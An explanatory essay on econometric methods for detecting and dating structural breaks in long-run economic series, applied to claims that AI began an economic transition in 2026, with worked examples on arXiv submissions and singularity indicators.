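# How to test whether AI has caused a large break in long-run economic trends

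## What is an inflection in a long-run trend, and what must be shown to date one?

On 19 August 2026 the payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors that "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". It based this claim on "a large inflection in long-run trends" and gave one example, a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the singularity as a hypothetical turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up, and credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with popularizing the term in 1993. The term is loose, and such a turning point seems hard to measure directly. A claim about long-run trends is easier to check because it concerns quantities that statistical agencies and companies already count. Economists have also spent decades working out how to tell whether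 such a quantity has departed from its earlier trend, mostly to learn when productivity growth slowed or sped up. Their concepts apply to AI with little change.

### Series, baseline and window

A series is one quantity measured repeatedly over time in the same way. One example is the US Census Bureau's monthly count of business applications, which are requests for an employer tax number that indicate an intention to start a business. If an agency changes what it counts, the figures before and after the change are two series under one name, and a jump where they join reflects the change in counting rather than the economy.

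A figure is high only relative to a baseline, which is an expectation of what the series would have done otherwise. Analysts usually get the baseline by fitting a trend to earlier data and extending it forward. A window is the span of dates used either to fit the trend or to compare new data with the baseline. For example, an analyst might fit a trend to 2012–2019 and compare the 2026 figures with it.

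People often use "baseline" more loosely. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (April 2026), the speaker showed the number of new businesses launching on Stripe each month since 2019. The number spiked at the start of the pandemic and "never went back to baseline", by which the speaker just meant the old level. A trend fitted to 2021–2025 would already include the pandemic jump, but one fitted to 2019 alone would not, so using one or the other would lead to quite different conclusions about 2026.

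A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series that its earlier behavior does not predict.

### Why economists draw growth on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a series starts at $y_0$ and grows at a constant rate $g$ each year. After $t$ years it stands at

$$y_t = y_0 (1+g)^t$$

A series that grows at a constant percentage rate curves upward on an ordinary chart, because each year's percentage applies to a larger amount. A series that starts at 100 and grows 2% a year adds 2 in its first year and about 14.5 in its hundred-and-first, although its growth rate has not changed. Over a long enough span, the curve seems to turn sharply upward near the right-hand edge of the chart, whatever year the chart ends.

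Taking logarithms removes the illusion:

$$\log y_t = \log y_0 + t \log(1+g)$$

This is a straight line in $t$, and its slope depends only on the growth rate. On a logarithmic scale (also called a ratio scale), equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes, so a steeper line means faster growth. The CORE Econ textbook unit *Uneven development on a global scale* gives the example of China, where income per person rose from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010, an average of 4.52% a year. But the first doubling took 22 years and the next took 13. The logarithmic chart shows the line getting steeper after the reforms of the late 1970s, while on the ordinary chart the early decades look almost flat and are hard to read.

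A trend can change in several ways, each with its own shape on this scale. A level shift is a one-off jump or drop after which the old growth rate resumes, so the line continues parallel to its former path. A growth break is a lasting change in the growth rate, so the line bends once and continues at a new slope. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of US economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in the slope of real national output.

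Accelerating growth is a stronger change than either. The growth rate keeps rising, so the line on the logarithmic chart keeps getting steeper. This is roughly what economists mean by a "singularity". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses the economist William Nordhaus's definition, in which information technology and AI cross some boundary after which growth rises rapidly as improvements cascade through the economy. In the Lab's simple account, if machines can replace labor entirely, output grows in proportion to the stock of capital, and with unchanging technology the growth rate would be constant. If technology also advances, the growth rate rises over time.

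"Inflection" does not specify which of these is meant. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve switches from bending downward to bending upward, or the reverse. A curve of constant growth has no such point. The S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a new technology has one, but it comes where the yearly additions stop growing and begin to shrink, which is nearly the opposite of what an executive means by the word. In ordinary speech, "inflection" means only that a line has turned upward noticeably. "Parabolic", which the speaker at Stripe's April event used for the rise in new firms, is no more exact. The parabola 1, 4, 9, 16 grows by a factor of 4, then 2.25, then 1.78. It is therefore slow compared with exponential growth that starts with the same factor, as the University of Maryland teaching page *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* (2007) points out.

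### Why the less important change looks larger at first

Suppose a series stands at 100 and has been growing 2% a year. It could jump 10% at once and then resume 2% growth, or its growth could rise to 4% and stay there, with no jump. For comparison, the last column below shows growth rising by one percentage point every year, from 3% in the first year to 12% in the tenth.

| Years after the change | No change | Level shift (10% jump, then 2%) | Growth break (4%) | Accelerating growth (3%, 4%, 5%, ...) |
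| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102.0 | 112.2 | 104.0 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 114.4 | 108.2 | 107.1 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 121.4 | 121.7 | 127.6 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.1 | 148.0 | 205.4 |

After one year, the three breaks rank in the reverse of their eventual order. The level shift is 10% above the old path, the growth break is two points above it, and the acceleration, which will eventually be much larger than both, is only one point above it. The growth break overtakes the level shift after about 4.9 years. From then on the gap widens without limit, while the level shift stays 10% above the old path.

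Year-over-year comparisons make this worse, because a single jump can produce twelve months of high growth figures. If a monthly series jumps 10% at the start of January and then goes back to growing 2% a year, its year-over-year growth will be 12.2% in every month from January through December, then fall back to 2% the following January. In early December 2026, a jump in January 2026 would still be inflating every such comparison.

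Real series are also noisy. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, note that US labor productivity growth (growth in real output per hour worked) typically swings from year to year by about as much as its underlying trend shifted in the early 1970s and again in the mid-1990s. A sensible forecaster facing that much noise should react only a little to each new figure. They found that a simple updating rule described what forecasters did in both periods very well:

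$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.115 \times (\text{latest growth} - \text{old estimate})$$

In the example above, this rule moves the forecaster's estimate of trend growth from 2% to about 2.2% one year after growth doubles to 4%, and the estimate takes nearly six years to reach 3%. One year after the 10% jump, which leaves trend growth unchanged, the estimate is about 3.2%. It takes five years of data before the rule gives a higher estimate for the series whose trend growth rose than for the one that jumped. The exact numbers depend on the 0.115, which is quite uncertain, but any cautious rule of this kind will err in the same direction.

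Something like this happened with the productivity acceleration of the 1990s, which economists now generally date to the middle of the decade. But according to a table compiled by Edge and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office put long-run productivity growth at 1.2% in early 1997 and 1.8% in early 1999. Its estimate did not reach 2.3% until 2000.

The passage of time did not settle what kind of change the 1990s boom had been, either. In *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth*, McCririck and Rees (2016) found no lasting rise in the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain, during the 1990s. They concluded that growth had sped up only temporarily, while productivity moved to a higher level. They did find a break in the early 1970s, when growth fell from 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. They estimate that without this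 break, US output per person would have been around 45% higher by the time they wrote. Judging by how households and firms behaved, people's expectations took up to three decades to catch up.

Part of the problem is that official figures are revised after publication, so estimates of the trend depend on which data vintage (the version available on a given day) an analyst uses. In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) separated the effect of these revisions from the effect of hindsight, meaning the new years of data that arrive later. They found that hindsight changes estimates of the trend more than revisions do. Better measurement today would help somewhat, but analysts would still need to wait for later data.

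### Four questions inside one claim

To say that AI began a transition on a particular date is to make several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Is there a break? The series has to have left its baseline by more than its ordinary ups and downs would explain, and the change has to last.
2. When did it come? The answer is a break date, which is properly an interval and not a day. Even without any noise, a monthly series can only place a change between one month and the next.
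3. Did AI cause it? This is attribution, and it means ruling out whatever else was happening at the time.
4. Is it large enough? "Transition" implies a threshold, some size, duration and breadth of change that people agreed on before looking at the result.

Testing whether a trend broke and estimating when it broke are separate statistical problems. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) lists the methods for each as distinct innovations. A researcher can be confident that something changed and have only a vague idea of when.

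Showing that a trend broke, and when, doesn't establish what caused the break or how large it was. US labor productivity is an example. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, reports that it grew about 1.5% a year through the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Even if this is a real break and the date is right, AI may not have caused it. Syverson thinks the timing is some evidence against AI as the sole initial cause, because AI investment was then small relative to the economy, and because business formation and job switching had picked up as the country came out of the pandemic. He allows that AI may be contributing by now. The faster pace would leave income per person 7% higher after a decade, which Syverson calls substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004.

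Knowing that AI caused a change doesn't show that a long-run trend has broken. Syverson notes that a few case studies have convincingly shown AI raising productivity in particular businesses. Those studies leave open whether national productivity has broken from its trend. The pandemic jump in new businesses on Stripe was clear and easy to date, but it came well before the AI tools that Stripe now has in mind, so those tools can't have caused it.

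### What makes an indicator testable

An indicator can support a claim of this kind only if some result would count against the claim. It also needs a stated baseline, a definition that nobody can change along the way, and public data that people who doubt the claim can use to repeat the calculation. "US business applications will stay at least 15% above their 2022–2025 trend throughout 2027" meets all these requirements (the 15% is only illustrative), while "Firm creation is surging" meets none. The letter from Stripe gives no figure for the "huge increase" in the rate of firm creation. It says that the company had incorporated its 100,000th business through Atlas, its product for forming Delaware corporations, and that Atlas now accounts for over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations, but a running total and a market share don't show how fast the rate has risen. Kahn reports that the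 company later told Fortune new sign-ups were up 50% on a year earlier, but this is a comparison with a single year, not with a trend.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, a good example of the alternative, follows 12 named series, such as output growth, real interest rates and electricity generation. For each series, the Lab fits a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, simulates the range of values that ordinary fluctuation could produce, and checks where the latest year's value falls in that range. A value at or above the 95th percentile is "strong evidence" of an economic transformation, and a value from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild". A value at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory evidence", so the indicators can also provide evidence against the hypothesis. On 1 July 2026 the Lab rated two indicators strong, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory,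 and saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The neutral indicators included growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity.

The Lab's two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Its notes describe both as continuing a historical upward trend. Under the Lab's published method, a series can earn the top rating this way because the Lab holds the baseline flat at the level the trend had reached in 2010, rather than extending the trend forward. The Lab chose this deliberately so that a persistent rise would count as evidence. This is reasonable for measuring how far the economy has moved toward automation, but it is the wrong baseline for finding a break, because a series that has kept rising on the same trend since the 1990s can still pass.

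## How do statisticians find and date a break in a series?

The basic method is to fit one trend to all the data, then fit separate trends to the data before and after a candidate date, and compare the fits. Two trends always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. The improvement has to be larger than chance would usually produce in a series with no break, and most of the difficulty is in working out that threshold.

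### Testing a date named in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. It measures each fit by its sum of squared residuals (SSR): take the gap between each observation and the fitted trend, square it, and add up the squares. The test statistic is then

$$W = \frac{SSR_{\text{all}} - (SSR_{\text{before}} + SSR_{\text{after}})}{(SSR_{\text{before}} + SSR_{\text{after}})/(n - 2k)}$$

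where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of coefficients that may change. If only the average growth rate can change, $k$ is 1. The top of the fraction is the improvement from splitting the sample, and the bottom is the ordinary noise per observation. When nothing has changed and there are plenty of observations on both sides of the date, $W$ with $k = 1$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. This cutoff is the 5% critical value.

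$W$ can be large even when the break came at a different date from the one tested. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations whose average jumps halfway through. On a scale where about 3 is enough to reject constancy, the statistic was 377 at the true date, but still 13 a quarter of the way through the sample and 11 three-quarters of the way through. Similarly, if a series jumped in 2020 because of the pandemic, a Chow test for a break in January 2026 could reject constancy even if nothing happened in 2026.

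### Why a date chosen from the data needs a higher critical value

The 3.84 cutoff is valid only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data, which is hard to do. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which is widely believed to have slowed output in many countries. People believe this because output slowed afterwards, so anyone who now tests 1974 has already used the data to choose the date. The same problem applies to 1 January 2026, because Stripe announced that date in August, when more than half a year of figures was already available.

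The alternative is to admit to the search and correct for it. The analyst computes $W$ at every allowed date and keeps the largest value:

$$\sup W = \max_{0.15n \,\le\, T_1 \,\le\, 0.85n} W(T_1)$$

Here $T_1$ is the last observation before the candidate break. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but nobody could use it properly until Donald Andrews and others worked out, around 1990, how the maximum behaves when there is no break. With one coefficient and a search over the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% critical value is 8.68, according to the corrected table in Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. (Older lecture notes give 8.85, from a table that used a tenth as many simulations.)

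The cutoff rises from 3.84 to 8.68 because the search covers many dates, and each one is another opportunity for noise to look like a break. Among series with no break, $W$ exceeds 8.68 at a single date fixed in advance in about 1 in 300, but it exceeds 8.68 at one or more of the searched dates in 1 in 20. An analyst who searches for the best date and then applies the 3.84 cutoff will find a "break" in more than a third of series that have none.

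Even the higher critical value can be too low in practice. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, ran the test on a forecasting equation for US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and letting seven coefficients change. The largest $W$ was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72. Under the standard theory, a value that large has a 0.8% chance of occurring without a break. Hansen then ran the test on artificial data with no break, built from the same explanatory variables and residuals, and found a chance of 10.6%. Most economists would consider that too high to count the result as evidence of a break. The sample had about 200 observations, which is not unusually small for macroeconomics.

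The tables also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend of their own. This is usually true when testing for a break in a series' growth rate, but not when testing for a break in the slope of a trend line, which requires different critical values. The choice of test also depends on whether shocks to the series fade or permanently change its level. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes tests designed to work in either case.

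### How precise a break date can be

The analyst estimates the break date by choosing the split with the lowest total sum of squared residuals (SSR). Plotting the SSR for every candidate date is a useful check. The curve forms a sharp V if there is a single strong break, and a shallow dip if the break is weak or absent.

In the simplest case, where the average of a series shifts by $\delta$ and the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, a formula due to the econometrician Jushan Bai gives an approximate 95% interval for the date:

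$$\hat{T}_1 \pm 11 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the average of a monthly series shifts by one standard deviation of its monthly noise, the confidence interval for the break date runs 11 months either way. A shift twice as large narrows it to about three months either way, and a shift half as large widens it to 44 months. The formula doesn't include the number of observations, because data far from the break contain almost no information about the month it happened. Extra years of data do help to establish that there was a break and how big it was.

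These intervals may still be too narrow. In Hansen's GDP equation, the best date was the fourth quarter of 1980, and Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982. A more cautious method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gave a range from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011. Bai's intervals too often miss the true date when breaks are small, while Casini and Perron note that Elliott and Müller's can cover the whole sample even when breaks are very large. No agreed method does well on both counts. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) shows that its method for finding many breaks at once can reliably recover a window around each break but not the exact date, because neighboring dates fit almost equally well.

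### More than one break

A test for one break can miss the breaks in a series that has two. The problem is worst when a series rises and later returns to its old path, because no single split separates the unusual period in the middle from the normal periods on either side. Many economic series did roughly this during the pandemic.

Bai and Pierre Perron's method handles several breaks. For a given number of breaks $m$, it finds the set of dates that minimizes the total SSR:

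$$(\hat{T}_1, \dots, \hat{T}_m) = \arg\min \sum_{j=1}^{m+1} SSR(\text{segment } j)$$

Each segment must have some minimum length. Trying every combination of break dates quickly becomes slow, because there are about 3.1 million ways to place three breaks in 268 months. But these combinations reuse the same segments, and the series has at most 36,046 of them. The method computes the SSR of each segment once, then uses dynamic programming to find the segments that cover the series with the lowest total SSR.

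The analyst also has to choose $m$, the number of breaks. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If the test finds evidence of a break, the analyst checks whether adding one more would improve the fit enough, and repeats this until it doesn't. Starting instead by testing zero breaks against one is risky because the sequence can stop too early, for instance when a series rose and then fell back.

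Another option is an information criterion, which charges a model for each parameter it uses. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$BIC = n \ln\!\left(\frac{SSR}{n}\right) + p \ln n$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. The lowest BIC wins. With 201 monthly observations, each extra parameter costs $\ln 201 \approx 5.3$, so it has to reduce the SSR by at least 2.6% to be worth including.

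The BIC is convenient, but it doesn't fix the rate of false alarms in advance. In large samples, the fall in its first term when a break is added nearly equals $W$. If the analyst counts only the changed coefficient as a parameter, adding a break therefore improves the BIC once $W$ exceeds about 5.3, well below the critical value of 8.68. Counting the date as a parameter too doubles the threshold to 10.6. A BIC improvement of two or three points therefore isn't persuasive, but an improvement of 40 is strong evidence either way. In simulations by Bai and Perron, sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

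### How autocorrelation produces false alarms

All the critical values above are calculated as if each month's noise were independent of the noise in earlier months. In most economic series the noise is autocorrelated. A month above trend tends to be followed by another, because whatever caused the first (a wave of demand, a backlog, a tax deadline) is still having an effect. A run of high months can therefore look like a change in the average when it may be the effect of a single shock that lasted several months.

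The effect is easy to calculate if each month's noise carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the previous month's. For estimating an average, $n$ such months contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, this is a third of the actual number. An uncorrected $W$ then comes out about three times too large, and a Chow test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 26% of the time. Even at $\rho = 0.2$ the rate is about 11%. The interval for the break date widens by the same factor, so the 11 months in the earlier example would become 33 at $\rho = 0.5$.

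Analysts can replace the noise term in $W$ with an estimate that allows for autocorrelation. This helps, but Casini and Perron warn that the corrected tests can still reject the hypothesis of no break too often when the correlation is strong. One remedy is to simulate the critical value from artificial series that have no break but the same autocorrelation as the real one.

### The end-of-sample problem

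A supremum test normally does not look for breaks in the first or last 15% of the sample, because a trend fitted to only a few observations is very imprecise, so it can miss a recent break. The Census Bureau's monthly business applications from July 2004 to October 2026 make 268 months, of which 15% is about 40. The latest break the test could consider would therefore begin around June 2023. It could not consider a break in January 2026 until the series ran to about October 2029.

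Excluding just 5% of the sample at each end raises the critical value from 8.68 to 9.71 and moves the latest testable break only to about September 2025. The test is also weak near the edges, so it would probably miss a moderate break there. Dropping early years instead, until ten months make up 15% of the sample, would start the sample in spring 2021 and leave no pre-pandemic data to fit a trend to.

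Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test for breaks near the end of a series, which works even if only one observation follows the suspected break. Chow also had a test for short final periods, but it requires noise that is independent from one observation to the next and follows a bell curve. The average of many observations after the break would behave predictably whatever the noise looked like, but the average of ten may not. Andrews's test therefore judges the observations after the suspected break by comparing them with the earlier history of the series.

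For a suspected break in January 2026, with 258 earlier months and $m = 10$ months since, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Fit the no-break model to all 268 months and take the residuals for the last ten.
2. Combine them into one number, $S$. If the model has only a constant, $S$ is the square of their sum divided by ten, so it is large when the residuals lean the same way.
3. Compute the same number for every run of ten consecutive months in the earlier data. There are 249 such runs. For each one, refit the model without roughly the first half of the run, so that the run has less influence on its own yardstick.
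4. The p-value is the share of the earlier runs whose number is at least as large as $S$.

The result for 2026 is significant at the 5% level only if no more than 12 of the 249 earlier runs equal or exceed it. The method works without a normal distribution, and ordinary autocorrelation has little effect on the result because the earlier runs are autocorrelated in the same way. It does require the past to be a fair sample of how the series behaves without a break, which the pandemic makes doubtful. A six-month surge in 2020 falls at least partly within 15 of the runs. If all 15 gave larger numbers than 2026, the p-value could not fall below 6%, however unusual 2026 was compared with every other year. The analyst would have to model the pandemic separately or leave it out, and should state that choice before running the test.

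Hansen applied the test to the last three years of the GDP data, once for each of eight forecasting horizons. One p-value was 0.02, and the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.95. For the horizon with the 0.02, a version of the test that adjusts for correlation between the residuals gave 0.29. Hansen concluded that there was no sign of instability, which seems right, since one low value in eight tests is not surprising.

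A rejection would mean only that the last ten months differed from earlier ten-month periods. Either a temporary surge or a lasting break could cause this, and no test can distinguish between them until more data arrive.

### Watching a series as new data arrive

Waiting for more data and rerunning the test each month creates another problem. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) shows that anyone who keeps applying a one-time test as data arrive will eventually find a break that does not exist, with probability one.

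If a model is still correct, the sum of its forecast errors after $n$ months will typically be around $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one error. A one-time test uses a cutoff in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the sum will probably be inside the cutoff at any single date. But over an unlimited number of dates, the sum will eventually exceed the cutoff, whatever fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ it uses, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

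Chu and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cutoff with a boundary that widens slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, set so that the chance of ever crossing it is 5% if nothing changes. One of their two procedures tracks the running sum of forecast errors (CUSUM, for "cumulative sum"). The other re-estimates the model's coefficients as data arrive and tracks how far they move from their original values.

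In *strucchange*, a guide to their software for these tests, Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues give an example using US household income and spending. They fitted a model to data from 1986–1989, which they assumed was a stable period, and fixed the 5% significance level before monitoring began. The data for 1990 raised no alarm. When they added the following years, the first alarm came in December 1991. A version of the test that compared shorter stretches of data raised an alarm two months earlier. The date of an alarm is not an estimate of the break date, because evidence has to build up first. A small change or a noisy series can delay the alarm for a long time.

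For AI, this suggests fixing the history period, the boundary and the version of the data now, then monitoring from 2027 onwards. Monitoring can't be backdated to January 2026, because a rule written in December 2026, with knowledge of how the year went, is a one-time test with the date already chosen.

### A worked example: papers posted to arXiv

The physicist Contaldi (2026) has applied many of these methods to the monthly number of papers submitted to arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post work before journals publish it. AI does seem to have produced a recent break in this series, which goes back to July 1991. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction.

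Although the record starts in 1991, Contaldi fitted the model only to data from January 2010 on, when the mix of subjects was fairly stable. October 2026 is left out because the month was incomplete and arXiv had just changed its rules. This leaves 201 months. The model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with corrections for the calendar:

$$\ln N_t = a + bt + \sum_j c_j\,(t-\tau_j)_+ + s_{\text{month}} + w \ln\!\left(\frac{D_t}{\bar{D}}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

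$N_t$ is the number of submissions and $b$ sets the initial growth rate. The term $(t-\tau_j)_+$ is zero before the date $\tau_j$ and counts the years since then, so each $c_j$ is the change in the line's slope at $\tau_j$. Contaldi calls these dates knots. The $s$ terms give each calendar month its own usual level, to account for conference deadlines and summer holidays. $D_t$ is the number of weekdays in the month, which ranges from 20 to 23. Including it lowered the BIC by 65, more than some of the breaks did.

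Contaldi fixed two knots in advance, at April 2020 and April 2021, to absorb the pandemic surge and the correction after it. A computer then tried every month as the location of further knots and compared the results by BIC.

Adding one extra knot lowered the BIC by 83. The best date for it was around the turn of 2022–2023, with a range from October 2022 to February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of this range, on 30 November 2022. But adding a second extra knot lowered the BIC by another 41 and moved the first to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. The best date for the second was between December 2025 and February 2026. Contaldi concludes that the mid-2022 break cannot be distinguished from the recovery after the pandemic, and that the later break is robust. A third knot anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 made the BIC worse.

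The residuals had an autocorrelation of 0.21, so Contaldi recalculated with the effective number of months. This lowered the improvement that the second knot gave from 41 to 25, which is still large.

I would put less weight on this than on a break in the middle of a series, though.

A standard supremum test on these 201 months could not have considered any break after about March 2024. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on September 2026, a record month with 40,363 submissions. Without it, the second knot stays in the same place, but the improvement in BIC falls from 41 to 20, or 12 after the correction for autocorrelation. Because the model's knots only allow changes in slope, the fit can't distinguish a lasting change in growth from a shift to a higher level of submissions.

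The comparison between fields is more persuasive. For each field, Contaldi fitted a trend to submissions from January 2022 to November 2025, then measured how far above that trend submissions were, on average, from December 2025 to September 2026. The figures below for every field except computer science exclude papers that are also labelled computer science.

| Field | Excess over trend | Growth, Jan–Sep 2025 | Growth, Jan–Sep 2026 | Best single break |
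| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All outside computer science | 17.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% | February 2026 |
| Mathematics | 26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% | March 2026 |
| Statistics | 26.1% | 15.1% | 38.3% | May 2025 |
| Economics | 17.2% | 22.5% | 33.9% | December 2024 |
| Particle physics, theory | 14.5% | 4.3% | 21.6% | December 2025 |
| Particle physics, experiment | 14.6% | 13.8% | 10.6% | March 2023 |
| Astrophysics | 8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% | September 2024 |
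| Quantitative biology | −12.0% | 19.7% | −3.4% | September 2025 (weak) |
| Computer science | 5.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% | March 2026 (weak) |

The two breaks in the total have different sources. Between 2022 and late 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, while the number in computer science grew 24% a year. The earlier acceleration therefore came from the boom in research about AI, and three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields. After November 2025, submissions outside computer science rose 17% above their trend, while submissions in the main AI category were not above trend. Mathematics accounts for almost half of the extra papers outside computer science, and its submissions more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026.

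Contaldi attributes the second break to AI agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, several of which came out in the last quarter of 2025. The increase was generally larger in fields where a researcher can do the whole job at a desk. Single-author papers also rose, by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. But the one available survey of AI agent use doesn't match this pattern, since economists and social scientists used a popular coding agent most and mathematicians least. Contaldi argues that what matters is how well the tools do a field's core work. This is plausible given what AI did in mathematics in 2026, but the explanation came after the result.

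The break dates match the late-2025 releases less closely than the totals do. In statistics, economics and astrophysics, the best-fitting single break came months before those releases, and Contaldi describes the change in these fields as a gradual steepening. In mathematics, the range for the break is March to April 2026.

Experimental particle physics serves as a control. Its researchers share conferences, funders and publishing habits with the theorists, but their papers report measurements from large collaborations, which an agent can't produce. If agents caused the surge, output should have accelerated in theory but not in experiment. Growth rates fit this pattern: growth in theory rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experiment fell from 13.8% to 10.6%, with no break in 2025 or 2026. But experiment also ran 14.6% above its own trend, practically the same excess as theory. Contaldi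 discounts this figure because its statistical significance is low and the fitted trend is noisy and nearly flat, at 1.7% a year. That is fair, but it leaves the comparison of excesses inconclusive, so only the growth rates support the agent explanation.

The same problem affects the other excess figures to a lesser degree. Contaldi's significance scores account for the scatter of the ten recent months but not for the uncertainty in the trend extended to those months. With a 47-month trend, including that uncertainty would cut the scores by about a third. The score for all fields outside computer science would fall from 16 to about 11, still far above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The score for experimental particle physics would fall from 3.4 to about 2.3, and the score for computer science would fall from 2.6 to about 1.8, which is below the cutoff.

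There are only ten months of data after the break, and the evidence that AI caused it is limited to the timing and the pattern across fields. Contaldi acknowledges that an unrelated change in the more formal fields in early 2026 would look similar, though no such change is known. A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. arXiv cited a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers when it limited each submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October 2026. The limit had not visibly reduced submissions by 23 October, but if it does, counts from October onwards won't be fully comparable with earlier ones.

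## How should the baseline and the window be chosen?

Every test for a break compares new data with a trend fitted to an earlier period. Choosing a different period, or extending the trend differently, can reverse the result. The Transformation Tracker, the 12-series tracker described earlier, is a useful example because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has published all of its choices. The Lab launched the tracker on 10 June 2026 as part of a set of AI indicators. It builds on a list of indicators by William Nordhaus, whose definition of the singularity the Lab uses.

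### Nordhaus's six indicators

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what national statistics would look like if computing began to drive explosive growth. (A journal published the paper in 2021. The figures below come from the 2017 version.)

In Nordhaus's model, everything depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs, above all labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper capital by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the labor that capital can't replace ends up limiting growth. The growth rate of output is

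$$g_Y = \alpha\left(h + \frac{sY}{K}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,n$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, $h$ is how fast capital improves each year, $s$ is the share of output $Y$ that people invest, $K$ is the capital stock and $n$ is the growth of the labor force. With an elasticity above 1, $\alpha$ climbs toward 1, so slow growth in labor matters less and less. Output per unit of capital eventually keeps rising too, because the capital keeps improving, and growth then speeds up without limit. Nordhaus simulated this with a fixed labor force, capital that improves 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years.

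The six indicators follow from this model, apart from the last, which is a check on the official statistics.

| Indicator | Why it should rise | What Nordhaus found for the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutability of capital for labor | Explosive growth requires an elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous: estimates were close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating output shows up here, though other causes could raise it too | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
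| Capital's share of income | Capital takes over work that labor used to do | Positive: up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 |
| Ratio of capital to output | Fast-improving capital accumulates faster than output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Firms shift toward the capital that improves fastest | Positive, although the share of computer equipment had recently fallen |
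| Productivity growth missing from the accounts | Official figures may overlook digital improvements | Negative: no broad acceleration in industries outside information technology |

A separate test on consumer spending was also negative. Products whose prices fell fastest made up a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slows overall growth a little.

Nordhaus then estimated when the singularity, defined as growth above 20% a year, would arrive. In the simulation, growth passes that level when capital's share of income reaches 80%. The actual share was around 40% in the mid-2010s. Extending a recent trend of 0.47 percentage points a year gave a date of about 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the years used to fit the trend. The range could easily be wider, since the same rise would take two centuries at the 0.2 points a year that Nordhaus reports for the period since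 1990. The share of information capital was also more than a century from the level it would need to reach, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near".

### What the Lab kept and dropped

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped substitutability because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity growth because nobody regularly publishes figures for gains that the standard accounts miss. The Lab plans to add that measure later, using its own research.

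The ratio of capital to output had a different problem. The Lab could not say in advance which way it should move. Some kinds of capital may pile up before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, which would push it down. In Nordhaus's equations, the ratio rises if a machine that is twice as good counts as two machines, but eventually falls if it counts as one. The Lab was right to leave the ratio out, because an indicator can't test the hypothesis if both a rise and a fall could support it.

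The Lab added output growth, labor productivity growth, real interest rates (which theory links to expected growth) and two measures of energy use. It also added two measures of the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making the product and all its inputs without human labor.

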